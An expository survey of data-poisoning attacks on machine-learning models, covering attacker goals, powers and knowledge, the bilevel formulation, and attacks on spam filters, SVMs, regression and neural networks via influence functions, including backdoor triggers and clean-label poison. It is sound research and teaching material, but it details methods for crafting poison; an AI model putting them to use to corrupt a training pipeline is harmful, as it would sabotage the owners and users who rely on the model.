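# Data poisoning against gradient-trained models: how attackers use knowledge of the training process

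## What poisoning is and what the attacker must know

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters some training examples so that the model, when its owner trains it as usual, makes the errors the attacker wants. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways an outsider can do this without breaking into a system. The attacker can leave corrupted data on the web for automated collectors to gather, or send it directly to a system that learns from its users, such as a spam filter or a chatbot. Microsoft shut down its Twitter chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it had begun to post racist remarks, and *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) counts this as a case of poisoning outside the laboratory.

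Crude poisoning of that sort takes little more than access and persistence. An attacker who understands how the model learns can do more with fewer examples. Training is a calculation, so anyone who has all its inputs can run it in advance and see how a given example will change the model. Attackers rarely have all of those inputs. Whether an attack that works in a paper would work on somebody else's training run depends largely on which inputs the attacker needs and how well the attack still works if the attacker guesses them wrong.

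The *learner* is the training algorithm under attack together with the model it produces. A *poison point* is a training example that the attacker has added or altered, and the *poison fraction* is the share of the training set that the attacker controls.

### One step of training

A model is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters, which the literature writes together as θ. A *loss* function ℓ(θ, z) measures how badly the model does on a training example z when its parameters are θ. The *gradient* of the loss, ∇ℓ(θ, z), is a list of slopes, one for each parameter: it gives how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. To lower the loss, the learner moves each parameter a little way against its slope:

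θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇ℓ(θ(t), z)

Here t counts the steps and η is the *learning rate*, a small positive number that sets how far each step goes. In practice, a learner usually averages the gradients over a *batch*, a small group of examples typically drawn at random, before each step. The formula is the simplest *update rule*; other common rules rescale the gradient or mix in earlier ones. The whole path from the starting values θ(0) to the end of training is called the *training dynamics*. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) assume the simplest rule, with a learning rate that may change from step to step, when they analyse why their attack on image classifiers works in *Witches' Brew*.

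Suppose a model has a single parameter w and predicts wx from a number x. Its loss on an example with correct answer y is ½(wx − y)², so the gradient is (wx − y)x. Suppose also that w starts at its correct value, 1, and that η = 0.1. The attacker supplies an example with x = 1 and y = 6. The model predicts 1, so the gradient is 1 − 6 = −5. With this one example, the rule changes w to 1 − 0.1 × (−5) = 1.5, which is 50% above its correct value.

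The attacker could have picked the 6 by working backwards. With x = 1, the answer that takes the parameter from w to a desired value w′ is y = w + (w′ − w)/η. This formula contains the current parameter w and the learning rate η, so the attacker must know both. If η were 0.02 instead of 0.1, the same poison point would move w only to 1.1.

### Attacks before and after training ends

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they happen. After training, an attacker can mount an *evasion* attack, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged and alters the input, for instance by slightly changing an image's pixels until the model misclassifies it. Attackers can also query a trained model to extract private information about its training data. Poisoning happens earlier and changes the parameters, so the model can later get an input wrong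 even if nobody has altered that input.

That difference matters most when the attacker cannot change the input. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) describe an attacker who wants a malware detector to block a competitor's harmless program. The attacker cannot use evasion, because the competitor controls the program, but might succeed by poisoning the detector's training data.

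Poisoning the data also differs from tampering with the training. NIST uses the term *model poisoning* for attacks in which the attacker controls the parameters directly. This can happen in federated learning, where many participants compute updates on their own machines and send them to a central server. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of over 100 papers, describes an even more exposed arrangement, in which a customer outsources the whole training job to a firm that is itself the attacker. That attacker already knows most of what it needs about the training, because it chooses settings such as the learning rate and the order of the examples. The question of what the attacker must know is more interesting when the victim runs the training and the attacker supplies only data.

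### Goals

In an *indiscriminate* attack, the attacker tries to lower the model's overall accuracy. Security researchers also call this an availability attack, because a model that is wrong often enough is unusable.

In a *targeted* attack, the attacker wants to change the model's output on chosen inputs and leave it unchanged elsewhere. Cinà and colleagues give the example of a road-sign classifier that mistakes one particular stop sign for a speed limit sign but reads the others correctly. Such damage is hard to find by testing because the model's accuracy on ordinary test data barely changes. Suciu and colleagues measure collateral damage by dividing the poisoned model's performance by the clean model's. The closer the ratio is to 1, the harder the attack is to notice.

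A *backdoor* is a behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and shows only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels in the corner of an image. Usually the attacker adds the trigger to some training images and labels them all as one chosen class. After training, the model tends to assign any image with the trigger to that class. The attacker must therefore control both the training data and the input, and according to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require both. The attacker does not have to choose the input in advance, whereas a targeted attack without a trigger is normally built around a specific input that the attacker already has.

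Here, a "targeted" attack is one aimed at particular inputs. Biggio and Roli point out that some authors instead use the word for attacks that force a particular wrong answer, whichever inputs are involved.

### Powers

Attackers' control over the data varies as much as their goals. In much of the early work, the attacker adds new points and freely chooses both their inputs and their labels. In a *label-flip* attack, a more limited attacker, such as a dishonest annotator, can change only labels.

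It is also common for an attacker to control the inputs but not the labels. People who post pictures online often have no say in how others label them, and a malware author who submits a file to a detection company cannot label it harmless. Suciu and colleagues use the malware example to argue that many published attacks assume too much control. In a *clean-label* attack, the attacker changes only the inputs, usually by amounts too small to see, and the poison points keep labels that a human would call correct. Geiping and colleagues let their attacker alter a fraction of the training images, usually less than 1%, and change each pixel value by at most ε, where ε is no larger than 16. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a picture of a dog still looks like a dog and the label "dog" is still correct.

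The bound and the poison fraction make up the attacker's budget, and results obtained under different budgets are not directly comparable. Some attacks alter each example imperceptibly but need to alter a large part of the training set. Cinà and colleagues call control over that much data a very demanding assumption, since poisoning is usually possible because the data come from many separate contributors, and one attacker among them would struggle to control a substantial share.

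### Knowledge

Eight things determine, between them, how a learner will respond to a poison point.

| What the attacker may know | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Training data | The clean examples pull against the poison |
| Architecture | It fixes the function, and so the form of the gradient |
| Loss | It fixes what the learner tries to minimise |
| Optimiser settings | Learning rate, batch size, number of steps, any rescaling of the gradient |
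| Starting parameters | The path begins there |
| Order of examples | It decides which batch a poison point lands in, and when |
| Current parameters | The next gradient depends on them |
| Defence | The defender may remove some poison points or weaken their effect |

In a targeted attack, the attacker must also have the target or something close to it. Cinà and colleagues note that earlier work seldom stated this requirement, though some attacks fail when it isn't met.

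Some of these items are easier to get than others. Many developers *fine-tune* a public pretrained network, meaning they continue its training on a smaller dataset of their own. An attacker can download the same network and so has most of the starting parameters. A developer who trains from scratch draws the starting parameters at random, so an outsider cannot look them up. An attacker can see the current parameters only by watching the training or if the system publishes each new version.

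A *white-box* attacker knows all eight items in the table. A *black-box* attacker knows none of them, only what the system is for and perhaps how it answers queries. *Grey-box* covers the wide range in between, from an attacker who knows only the architecture to one who knows everything except the order of examples.

Published definitions are looser. NIST defines white-box as full knowledge and lists the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (settings that a person fixes before training). It also includes knowledge of the defence, which covers the *adaptive attack*, one designed against a specific defence. Biggio and Roli list the training data, the features (the form in which the learner receives its inputs), the learning algorithm with its objective, and the parameters or hyperparameters. Neither list includes the order of examples. This omission is harmless when a model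 always ends up at the same best fit, but an attacker targeting a deep network could satisfy either definition and still be unable to predict the next update.

The labels also vary from paper to paper. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), a study of poisoned regression models, uses *black-box* for an attacker who has never seen the training data but can collect a substitute set. *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020), which also studies attacks on regression, calls an attacker in nearly the same position *grey-box*. Suciu and colleagues found similar disagreements among papers on evasion and proposed replacing the labels with separate scales. Three scales cover the attacker's knowledge of the features, the algorithm and the training instances. The fourth, which they call leverage, is the set of features that the attacker can modify. Their example of a realistic victim,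 a commercial malware detector, fits none of the three box labels well because its architecture is public, its training data is private and only some of its features are known.

An attacker who lacks some of the knowledge can train a *surrogate model* to stand in for a learner they cannot inspect, compute the poison against it and hope for *transfer*, meaning that the poison also works on the real learner. Biggio and Roli distinguish the case where the attacker knows the kind of learner but has to collect other data from the case where the attacker must also guess the kind of learner. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) found no attack in its collection that worked in a purely black-box setting, and most of those labelled black-box relied on surrogates. This is partly because a poisoner must have some access to the training data to poison it, and anyone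 who knows that a system tells animals apart can guess that its training set contains pictures of animals.

Attackers rarely have full knowledge in practice, but researchers study the white-box attacker because a system that withstands someone who knows everything does not depend on secrecy for its safety. However, an attack that succeeds with full knowledge is only weak evidence that someone who knows just the architecture could succeed.

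### The attacker's problem in symbols

With goals, powers and knowledge fixed, the choice of poison becomes an optimisation problem. Write D for the clean training data, P for the poison points and A(θ) for a score that is high when a model with parameters θ does what the attacker wants. The attacker has to solve

maximise A(θ\*) over all permitted P,

where θ\* minimises the training loss on D and P together.

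The first line is the attacker's choice, and the second is the learner's ordinary training. The attacker's score depends on the result of that training, so this is a *bilevel problem*, meaning one optimisation nested inside another. The word "permitted" stands for the limits on the attacker, such as the number of poison points and how much each can be changed.

The three goals differ only in A. For an indiscriminate attack, Cinà and colleagues define A as the loss on clean examples held back from training. The learner minimises its training loss, while the attacker uses the poison to maximise the loss on these held-back examples, which are the same kind of data. For a targeted attack, the attacker wants a low loss on the target inputs with the wrong labels attached, plus a low loss on the clean held-back examples so that the model stays accurate. A backdoor attack uses the same two terms,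 with the trigger added to the target inputs.

Evasion is much easier than poisoning because the model's parameters are fixed, so the attacker can follow the gradient of the model's output with respect to the input. Moving a poison point slightly changes θ\* slightly, and in principle the attacker has to retrain the model to find out how. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) explains that poisoning is difficult because the attacker must work out how the new points will change the weights during training, and no general exact solution is available even with simplifying assumptions. Goldblum and colleagues recount that early attacks needed models simple enough for the inner problem to be solved exactly, and that later attacks used several steps of gradient descent instead. Geiping and colleagues call the direct approach intractable for deep networks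 because the attacker would have to backpropagate through the entire training run.

The phrase "θ\* minimises the training loss" also hides an assumption, namely that the minimum is all that matters. A deep network typically has many sets of parameters with almost equally low loss, and real training often stops before it settles at any of them. A more faithful version replaces the second line with the procedure itself:

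maximise A(θ(T)) over all permitted P,

where θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇ℓ(θ(t), B(t)) for t = 0, 1, …, T − 1.

B(t) is the batch at step t, which may contain some poison, ℓ is now the average loss over that batch, and T is the number of steps. Unlike the earlier version, this one includes the starting parameters, the learning rate and the order of the batches.

### One poison point among a hundred

The one-parameter model shows how far apart the two versions can be. Put the poison point x = 1, y = 6 into a training set with 99 clean points, all with x = 1 and y = 1, and train until w stops changing. At that stage the gradients add up to zero:

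99(w − 1) + (w − 6) = 0, which gives w = 1.05.

The same point moved w to 1.5 in a single update because that update used the poison alone. When the learner fits the whole training set, the 99 clean points offset most of the poison's effect, and the damage is a tenth as large. To make the final fit 1.5, an attacker would need one poison point with y = 51, or 11 copies of the point with y = 6, which would make up 10% of the enlarged training set.

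The attacker also needs different knowledge to predict each result. Predicting 1.05 requires the clean data, the form of the model and the loss, but not the starting value of w, the learning rate or the order of examples. An attacker who believes there are 99 clean points when there are 999 will get 1.005 instead. To predict 1.5, the attacker needs the current w and the learning rate but not the clean data, provided that the poison is alone in its batch. If the batch also contains all 99 clean points, the first update moves w only to 1.005.

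The order of the training points can determine how much the poison affects the final w. Suppose the learner starts at w = 1 and goes through the 100 points once, one at a time, with η = 0.1. If the poison comes last, training ends at w = 1.5. If it comes first, each later clean point removes a tenth of the remaining error, and w ends within 0.0001 of its correct value. If the learner keeps repeating the pass in the same order, w never settles, because it jumps to 1.5 each time the learner reaches the poison and then decays back towards 1. Its average over each pass is 1.05.

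Even the best poison point differs between the two cases. Suppose y must stay at 6, but the attacker can choose x and wants w as high as possible. The final fit is w = (99 + 6x)/(99 + x²), which peaks at about 1.084 when x is about 2.8. A single update from w = 1 adds 0.1 × x(6 − x), which is largest at x = 3 and raises w to 1.9. The two choices of x are close only because the model is so small.

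Attacks on the final solution exploit how the training set as a whole determines that solution, and suit models with a single best fit. Attacks on the training path exploit the model's current parameters and how the next update will change them. The distinction is less clear for deep networks, because their final solution depends on the path taken. Geiping and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the architecture but neither the starting parameters nor the batches, which means the attacker must find poison that works along most of the paths the network could take.

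## 2004–2015: attacks on models with a single best fit

Spam filters were an early target for poisoning because they learn from mail that strangers send. *Bayesian* filters were common in the early 2000s. Users train them by marking messages as spam or legitimate. The filter counts how often each word appears in each group, converts the counts into a spam probability for each word, and combines the probabilities of the words in a new message to score it.

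In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), Graham-Cumming describes two attacks on POPFile, a Bayesian spam filter, that he presented at MIT in 2004. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. He did better in the second, where he put a remote image in each message to detect whether it had arrived and trained a second Bayesian filter on the results. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had found a small set of words that could get a spam message delivered.

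This was mostly evasion, despite the title of his article. The words worked because of what POPFile had already learned from other mail. Researchers at Dalhousie University did attack the training that year. According to Graham-Cumming, they added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. The filter's precision, the share of messages marked as spam that were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

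Evasion can also turn into poisoning when a user corrects the filter. In *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) exploited the fact that POPFile counted every repetition of a word. They sent three spam messages padded with the words "thanks", "next" and "end", each repeated 1,000 times. POPFile let the messages through because those words were more common in legitimate mail. When the user reclassified the messages as spam, POPFile learned to treat the three words as signs of spam, and it then rejected a polite legitimate email that contained all of them. The attackers had already seen that email when they chose the words, but they point out that a spammer who sent hundreds of messages could choose the same words by chance.

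Graham-Cumming concluded in 2006 that poisoning was real but "either impractical or defeatable". In one of his tests, an attacker needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 spam messages delivered.

### One per cent of the mail

Two years later, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) described attacks that did far more damage with far fewer messages. They aimed to make SpamBayes, a popular open-source filter, reject legitimate mail until its owner stopped using it. The attacker can write anything in the body of a message but has little control over the header. The victim always correctly labels the attack messages as spam.

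SpamBayes starts from a raw score for each word w:

score(w) = s(w) / (s(w) + h(w))

Here s(w) is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h(w) is the share of legitimate messages that contain it. A score near 1 indicates spam. Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a word appears in 5 of the spam messages and 50 of the legitimate ones. Its score is 0.09, which is evidence that a message is legitimate. If the attacker then sends 101 spam messages that all contain the word, its score rises to 0.68, which is evidence of spam.

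The attacker can do this to nearly every word at once by putting a whole dictionary in each message. Nelson and colleagues tried an English dictionary of 98,568 words and a list of the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet discussion groups. The Usenet list worked better because it included slang and common misspellings. Adding 101 attack messages to a training set of 10,000, a poison fraction of 1%, made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate messages.

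The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because it counts messages rather than words. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that at 2% of the messages, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail together. Poison therefore made up about 86% of the words.

They also tested a targeted attack meant to block one expected email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, by filling the attack messages with words that email was likely to contain. They sent 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000 and repeated the experiment for 20 target emails. An attacker who guessed only 30% of the words in the target changed its classification 60% of the time.

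The targeted attack was also harder to filter out. Nelson and colleagues proposed training a small filter with and without each incoming message, and discarding the message if it made the filter noticeably worse. This caught every dictionary message in a preliminary test but could not tell the targeted ones from ordinary spam, because they affect how the filter classifies an email that has not arrived yet.

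Finding the best attack on SpamBayes does not require much mathematics. Adding one word to an attack message does not change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it, so the best attack includes every word that the victim's future mail might contain. The attacker needs some idea of the victim's vocabulary but not the training set. The order of the messages does not matter either, provided that the filter trains on all of them, because the counts are the same in any order.

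### How the best fit moves

In most other models, the effect of a poison point depends on the rest of the training data, so an attacker cannot choose the point one word at a time. The training path still does not matter for a large family of models. Their loss is *convex*, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Any point where the gradient of a convex loss is zero is a global minimum. If the loss also curves upwards in every direction, which a penalty on large parameters can ensure, it has only one minimum. Linear regression, logistic regression (a standard way to predict one of two classes) and the support vector machines described below all have convex losses.

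If the learner fully minimises a loss that has a single minimum, the attacker can ignore the starting parameters, the learning rate and the order of examples. The attacker only has to work out how changing a poison point shifts that minimum.

Write L(θ, z) for the total loss on the clean data plus one poison point z, and θ\* for the parameters that minimise it. At the minimum, the gradient with respect to the parameters is zero:

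∂L/∂θ (θ\*, z) = 0

If the attacker changes z slightly, the learner ends up at a slightly different θ\*, and the gradient there is zero again. The left-hand side therefore stays at zero as z changes, which means that its total derivative with respect to z is zero as well. Moving z affects the gradient directly, and it also affects it by shifting θ\*. The two effects have to cancel:

∂²L/∂θ∂z + H · dθ\*/dz = 0

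H is the *Hessian*, the table of second derivatives of L with respect to the parameters. It gives the curvature of the loss, or how quickly each slope changes as each parameter changes. If H has an inverse, then

dθ\*/dz = −H⁻¹ ∂²L/∂θ∂z

This is called the implicit derivative because it comes from an equation that θ\* satisfies rather than from a formula for θ\*. The last factor is how the gradient changes as the poison point moves. The inverse Hessian converts that change into a shift in the parameters, which is small where the loss is sharply curved and large where it is nearly flat.

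We can check the formula on the one-parameter model. With 99 clean points at x = 1, y = 1 and one poison point at x = 1 with answer y, the gradient is 99(w − 1) + (w − y). Its derivative with respect to w is 100, so H = 100. Its derivative with respect to y is −1. The formula gives dw\*/dy = −(1/100) × (−1) = 1/100. Raising y from 1 to 6 should therefore move w from 1 to 1.05, which matches the earlier result from solving for the best fit.

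The prediction is exact here only because w\* is a straight-line function of y. It is less reliable when the attacker changes x, because the derivative changes as x does. At x = 1 and y = 6, the formula gives dw\*/dx = 0.039, so moving x to 2 should raise w from 1.05 to 1.089, but refitting the model gives 1.078. An attacker who wants to move a point far therefore has to take small steps and recompute the derivative after each one.

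To use this, the attacker also needs the derivative of the score A with respect to the parameters. By the chain rule, dA/dz = (∂A/∂θ)(dθ\*/dz). The attacker fits the model, computes dA/dz, moves the poison point in the direction that raises A, and fits the model again.

### Support vector machines

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) applied this idea to the *support vector machine* (SVM), one of the most widely used classifiers of the time. An SVM separates two classes with a boundary chosen to leave a wide margin on either side. Each example x has a label y of +1 or −1, and the model predicts the label from the sign of a number f(x). Its loss on an example, the *hinge loss*, is max(0, 1 − y·f(x)). The loss is zero for points beyond the margin on the correct side and grows steadily as a point moves from the margin toward the wrong side.

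The hinge loss has a corner where y·f(x) = 1, so its second derivative does not exist there and the Hessian formula cannot be used as it stands. Biggio and colleagues worked instead from the conditions that hold at the SVM's optimum. Each training point has a weight between 0 and a constant C, which the learner's owner sets, and its position determines which weights are possible:

| Position of the training point | Weight |
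|---|---|
| Beyond the margin, on the correct side | 0 |
| Exactly on the margin | Between 0 and C |
| Inside the margin or on the wrong side | C |

Suppose the poison point moves so little that no training point changes rows. Weights of 0 and C then stay fixed, and only the weights of the points on the margin and the constant term that shifts the whole boundary can change. These changes must keep those points exactly on the margin and the weights of the two classes balanced. These conditions give as many linear equations as there are unknowns. Their solution has the same form as the implicit derivative, with a matrix for the margin points in place of the Hessian.

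The solution also contains the poison point's own weight as a factor. If the point moves beyond the margin on the correct side, its weight drops to zero and it no longer affects the SVM. The gradient then becomes zero and the attack can't improve the point any further, so the attacker needs a starting point well away from that region.

The algorithm goes like this:

1. Copy a clean point from one class and give it the label of the other.
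2. Fit the SVM to the training data and this poison point.
3. Compute how the hinge loss on a separate validation set changes as the poison point moves.
4. Move the point a small, fixed distance in the direction that raises this loss most.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the loss hardly rises any more.

The steps have to be small because the derivative is valid only while every training point stays in the same row of the table. The algorithm can still end at a local maximum, because the attacker's problem is not convex, although the learner's is. With a linear boundary, the damage can keep growing as the poison point moves outwards, so there may be no maximum. Biggio and colleagues therefore had to confine it to a box around the data.

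They tested the attack on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using pairs of digits such as 7 and 1. Each training set had 100 images and each validation set had 500. In the runs they show in detail, a single poison image raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The image began as an ordinary digit with the wrong label, which alone did much less harm. As the algorithm altered the image, it came to look more like the digit on its label. For example, the lower part of a 7 labelled as 1 straightened.

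Those runs were picked as examples, and averages over random training sets varied a good deal. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, a 2014 follow-up on the same pairs of digits, reports a less dramatic result for an experiment with several poison points, which had to make up at least 4–6% of the training data to produce an error of 15–20%. Its attack on the digits also ran five times from different starting points and kept the best result. The training sets were tiny, and one image in a hundred affects the fit much more than one in 60,000 would.

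The attacker in these experiments knows the learning algorithm and the actual training set. Biggio and colleagues call knowledge of the training set generally unrealistic and suggest that an attacker could collect similar data instead, but they do not test this. They also point out that an attacker can send any message to a spam filter but cannot make its users label the message as the attack requires. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes avoided this difficulty because the label it needed was the true one. The attacker must also turn the computed numbers back into a real object. Pixel values already form an image, but to attack a spam filter, the attacker would have to write an email with the computed word frequencies.

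### Teaching the wrong model

The SVM attack raises the error in whatever way it can. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, consider an attacker who has a particular wrong model in mind and wants to produce it as cheaply as possible. They borrowed the idea from *machine teaching*, the study of how a teacher who knows how a student learns can design the best lesson. In their version the student is the learner, the lesson is the poisoned training set and the teacher is hostile. (Later work extends this to teaching a learner step by step during training.)

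Let D₀ be the original training set and D the version that the attacker supplies. The problem is to

minimise R(θ\*) + E(D, D₀) over all permitted D,

where θ\* minimises the training loss on D.

R is the attacker's *risk*, for example the squared distance between the learned parameters and the ones the attacker wants. E is the *effort*, the amount the attacker has changed the data. Biggio and colleagues optimise one poison point at a time, whereas Mei and Zhu's method can alter the whole training set together and penalises each change.

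Mei and Zhu make this bilevel problem tractable by replacing the learner's optimisation with its *Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions*, the equations and inequalities that hold at the optimum of a constrained problem. Without constraints, these conditions reduce to the gradient being zero. If the learner's problem is convex and sufficiently well behaved, any parameters that satisfy them are optimal, so the attacker can use the conditions as constraints in place of the requirement that θ\* minimises the training loss. This leaves the attacker with a single optimisation problem.

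The attacker can solve this problem by gradient descent on the data D. Differentiating the KKT equations, as above, shows how the parameters respond to each change in D. The attacker then moves D a little in the direction that lowers risk plus effort, brings it back within the permitted set if necessary and refits the model. The method requires changes that can be made gradually, such as altering a measurement, so it does not cover flipping a label.

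The first experiment used an SVM trained on 1,600 wines to separate good wines from bad ones using 11 chemical measurements. The attacker wanted alcohol to look like the only measurement that mattered. The optimised attack reached the desired weights with an effort of 370, compared with 515 for a simpler attack that moved each wine just far enough to suit the target model. Most of the changes were to the alcohol values.

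A second attack made a logistic regression spam filter ignore the word "credit", which is a useful sign of spam. The attack raised the word's frequency in legitimate emails and lowered it in spam until it no longer distinguished them. This took an effort of 232, compared with 390 for setting the frequency to zero in all 4,601 emails, which would have had the same effect. A spammer could hardly carry out this attack, because it involves editing other people's legitimate mail, but someone with write access to the training database might be able to.

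The clearest example uses the number of days that Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted to these data slopes downwards by about 0.1 days a year, which indicates warming. The attacker wants to hide this trend by changing the recorded numbers, and the easiest way to do so depends on how effort is measured.

If effort is the sum of the squared changes, the best attack adjusts almost every year slightly, tilting the whole record until the line is flat. With a slope of −0.1, each year changes by 0.1 days for every year of distance from 1950, so no year changes by more than 5 days. If effort is the sum of the absolute changes, the best attack alters only the final year, which has the most leverage on the slope, and raises it by about 172 days. Anyone who looked at the data would notice that change, but the tilted record would be much harder to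 spot. Mei and Zhu suggest that defenders could direct human checks to the extreme points where an attack on a single record is most likely.

This example also shows that an attack on a model with a single best fit can mostly succeed even when the attacker is somewhat wrong about the fit. The slope is a linear function of the recorded days, so an attacker who believed it was −0.1 when it was really −0.12 would still remove five-sixths of the trend. Mei and Zhu did not test such mistaken beliefs. They assume full knowledge of the learning algorithm, including the value of C in the wine experiment, which they describe as a strong assumption that serves as a starting point. Their attacker also starts with the original data.

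### Why the method fails on neural networks

Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues write in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) that researchers had previously used this approach only against learners with convex objectives. One obstacle to extending it is the size of the Hessian. Storing the Hessian of a model with p parameters takes memory proportional to p², and inverting it takes time proportional to p³. A network with a million parameters, small by current standards, has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which would fill four terabytes at four bytes each.

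Attackers can partly avoid this problem because they need only the product of the inverse Hessian and one vector. They can find this product by solving a system of linear equations step by step. Each step multiplies the Hessian by a vector, which attackers can approximate by comparing two gradients, without computing the full Hessian. Influence functions, which estimate how a single training example affects a trained model, use the same derivative and can be computed the same way.

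Even with a faster calculation, the formula can be wrong if the learner stops before reaching the minimum. Muñoz-González and colleagues stress that it needs the training problem to be solved accurately, which may take too much computation for a deep network. If the learner in the one-parameter model takes only ten steps with η = 0.1, averaging the gradient over all 100 points each time, the true effect of the poison answer on the result is dw/dy = (1 − 0.9¹⁰)/100, or about 0.0065. The implicit derivative is still 0.01, roughly 50% larger, because it does not depend on the number of steps.

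A neural network's many minima are harder to get around. About the simplest network with two layers has two parameters, u and v, and predicts uvx. If the training data are all x = 1 and y = 1, then u = v = 1 fits perfectly, but so does u = 4 with v = 1/4, or any other pair whose product is 1. These minima form a curve along which the loss is constant, so the Hessian has no inverse at any of them, and the formula for dθ\*/dz, which requires that inverse, can't be used.

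All of these pairs make the same predictions, but poison changes those predictions by different amounts. One update on the point x = 1, y = 6 with η = 0.1 raises the product uv from 1 to 2.25 if training starts from u = v = 1, and from 1 to about 9.3 if it starts from u = 4 and v = 1/4. In larger networks, minima that fit the training data equally well can also give different predictions on new inputs, which are the ones the attacker wants the model to get wrong.

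## 2017: influence functions and differentiating through training

Two papers from 2017 extended gradient-based poisoning to neural networks. The first used the existing formula for how the best-fit parameters change when the training data changes, and applied it to the last layer of a network, where the loss is convex. The second differentiated through the training run itself, so it doesn't require training to reach a minimum.

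### The influence of one example

An *influence function* estimates how a trained model would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for small datasets. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted it to modern models to identify the training examples responsible for a given prediction.

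Suppose the parameters θ\* minimise the average loss over n training examples, and the learner then gives example z a little extra weight ε. The minimum moves at the rate

dθ\*/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(θ\*, z)

where H is the Hessian of the average loss. This is the implicit derivative again, taken with respect to the example's weight instead of its contents. Every example starts with a weight of 1/n, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. That changes the parameters by about (1/n)H⁻¹∇ℓ(θ\*, z), and nobody has to retrain the model to find this out.

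In the one-parameter model with 99 clean points and the poison point x = 1, y = 6, the best fit is w = 1.05. H = 1, and the gradient at the poison point is 1.05 − 6 = −4.95. The formula predicts that removing the point will lower w by 0.0495, to 1.0005, but the correct value is 1. The error arises because the formula treats a change of 1/100 in the point's weight as if it were infinitely small.

An attacker with a chosen target wants to know how changing the input x of a training example will affect the loss on that target. The chain rule gives

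−(1/n) ∇ℓ(θ\*, target)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∂²ℓ/∂θ∂x (θ\*, z)

For an image, this is a list of slopes, one for each pixel value. Koh and Liang point out that for continuous data, an attack using these slopes is mathematically equivalent to the earlier attacks on SVMs and logistic regression. They reduced the computation enough to use the method on larger models. The first two factors, the target's gradient and the inverse Hessian, are the same for every training example, so the attacker multiplies them once and reuses the result. Koh and Liang estimated this product by repeatedly correcting a guess, using the Hessian of one randomly chosen example at each step. For a classifier trained on 55,000 handwritten digits, ten repeats of 5,000 steps gave accurate estimates.

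### Dogs and fish

Koh and Liang tested the attack on Inception v3, a public image network. They froze every layer except the last, which they trained to tell dogs from fish. Training the last layer is logistic regression on the features that the frozen layers compute, so the loss is convex, as the formula requires. The attacker still has to differentiate through the whole network to find which pixels to change.

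The training set contained 900 images of each animal, and the clean model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. Koh and Liang attacked each of the 591 separately. They moved the pixels of a training image a small step in the direction that raised the loss on the target, retrained the last layer, and repeated this for 100 rounds. Altering one training image changed the prediction on 335 targets, or 57%. Altering two changed it on 77%, and altering ten changed it on all but one.

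Measured in pixels, the alterations were less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class. In the features that reach the last layer, they were about as large as that average distance, measured the same way, so a defender who examined the features might notice them. Ambiguous images made especially effective poison because the model was already unsure about them. Altering one picture that contained both a dog and a fish changed the predictions on 16 of 30 photographs of the first author's dog.

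Koh and Liang kept the changes so small that rounding each pixel to the usual 256 levels would restore the original image. The changes were therefore invisible on a screen, but saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would also erase them, so the attack as tested needs a victim who trains on the unrounded values. They also expected the attack to become harder with more training examples, because it relies on making the model overfit in a direction in which the data vary little.

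### Where the estimate breaks down

None of this shows that the formula works when the victim trains every layer. Koh and Liang also checked it on a small convolutional network, which applies the same filters across an image. The network had 2,616 parameters and had not converged, and its loss curved downwards in some directions. They added a small constant to the diagonal of the Hessian, a technique called *damping*, so that it had a usable inverse. The predicted effects of removing training examples then had a correlation of 0.86 with the effects they measured by retraining.

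Influence estimates were less accurate for larger networks. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) ranked the 40 training images estimated to have the most influence on a test image, then retrained the network without each one in turn to obtain the true ranking. The table gives the rank correlation between the estimated and true rankings for the test image with the highest loss, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

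| Network | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | Not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

All these networks used *weight decay*, a penalty on large parameters. In a much smaller network trained on measurements of iris flowers, removing the penalty lowered the correlation from 0.97 to 0.51. Widening a layer from 8 units to 50 lowered it from 0.82 to 0.56. The correlation also varied with the test image, from 0.38 to 0.92 on the small convolutional network.

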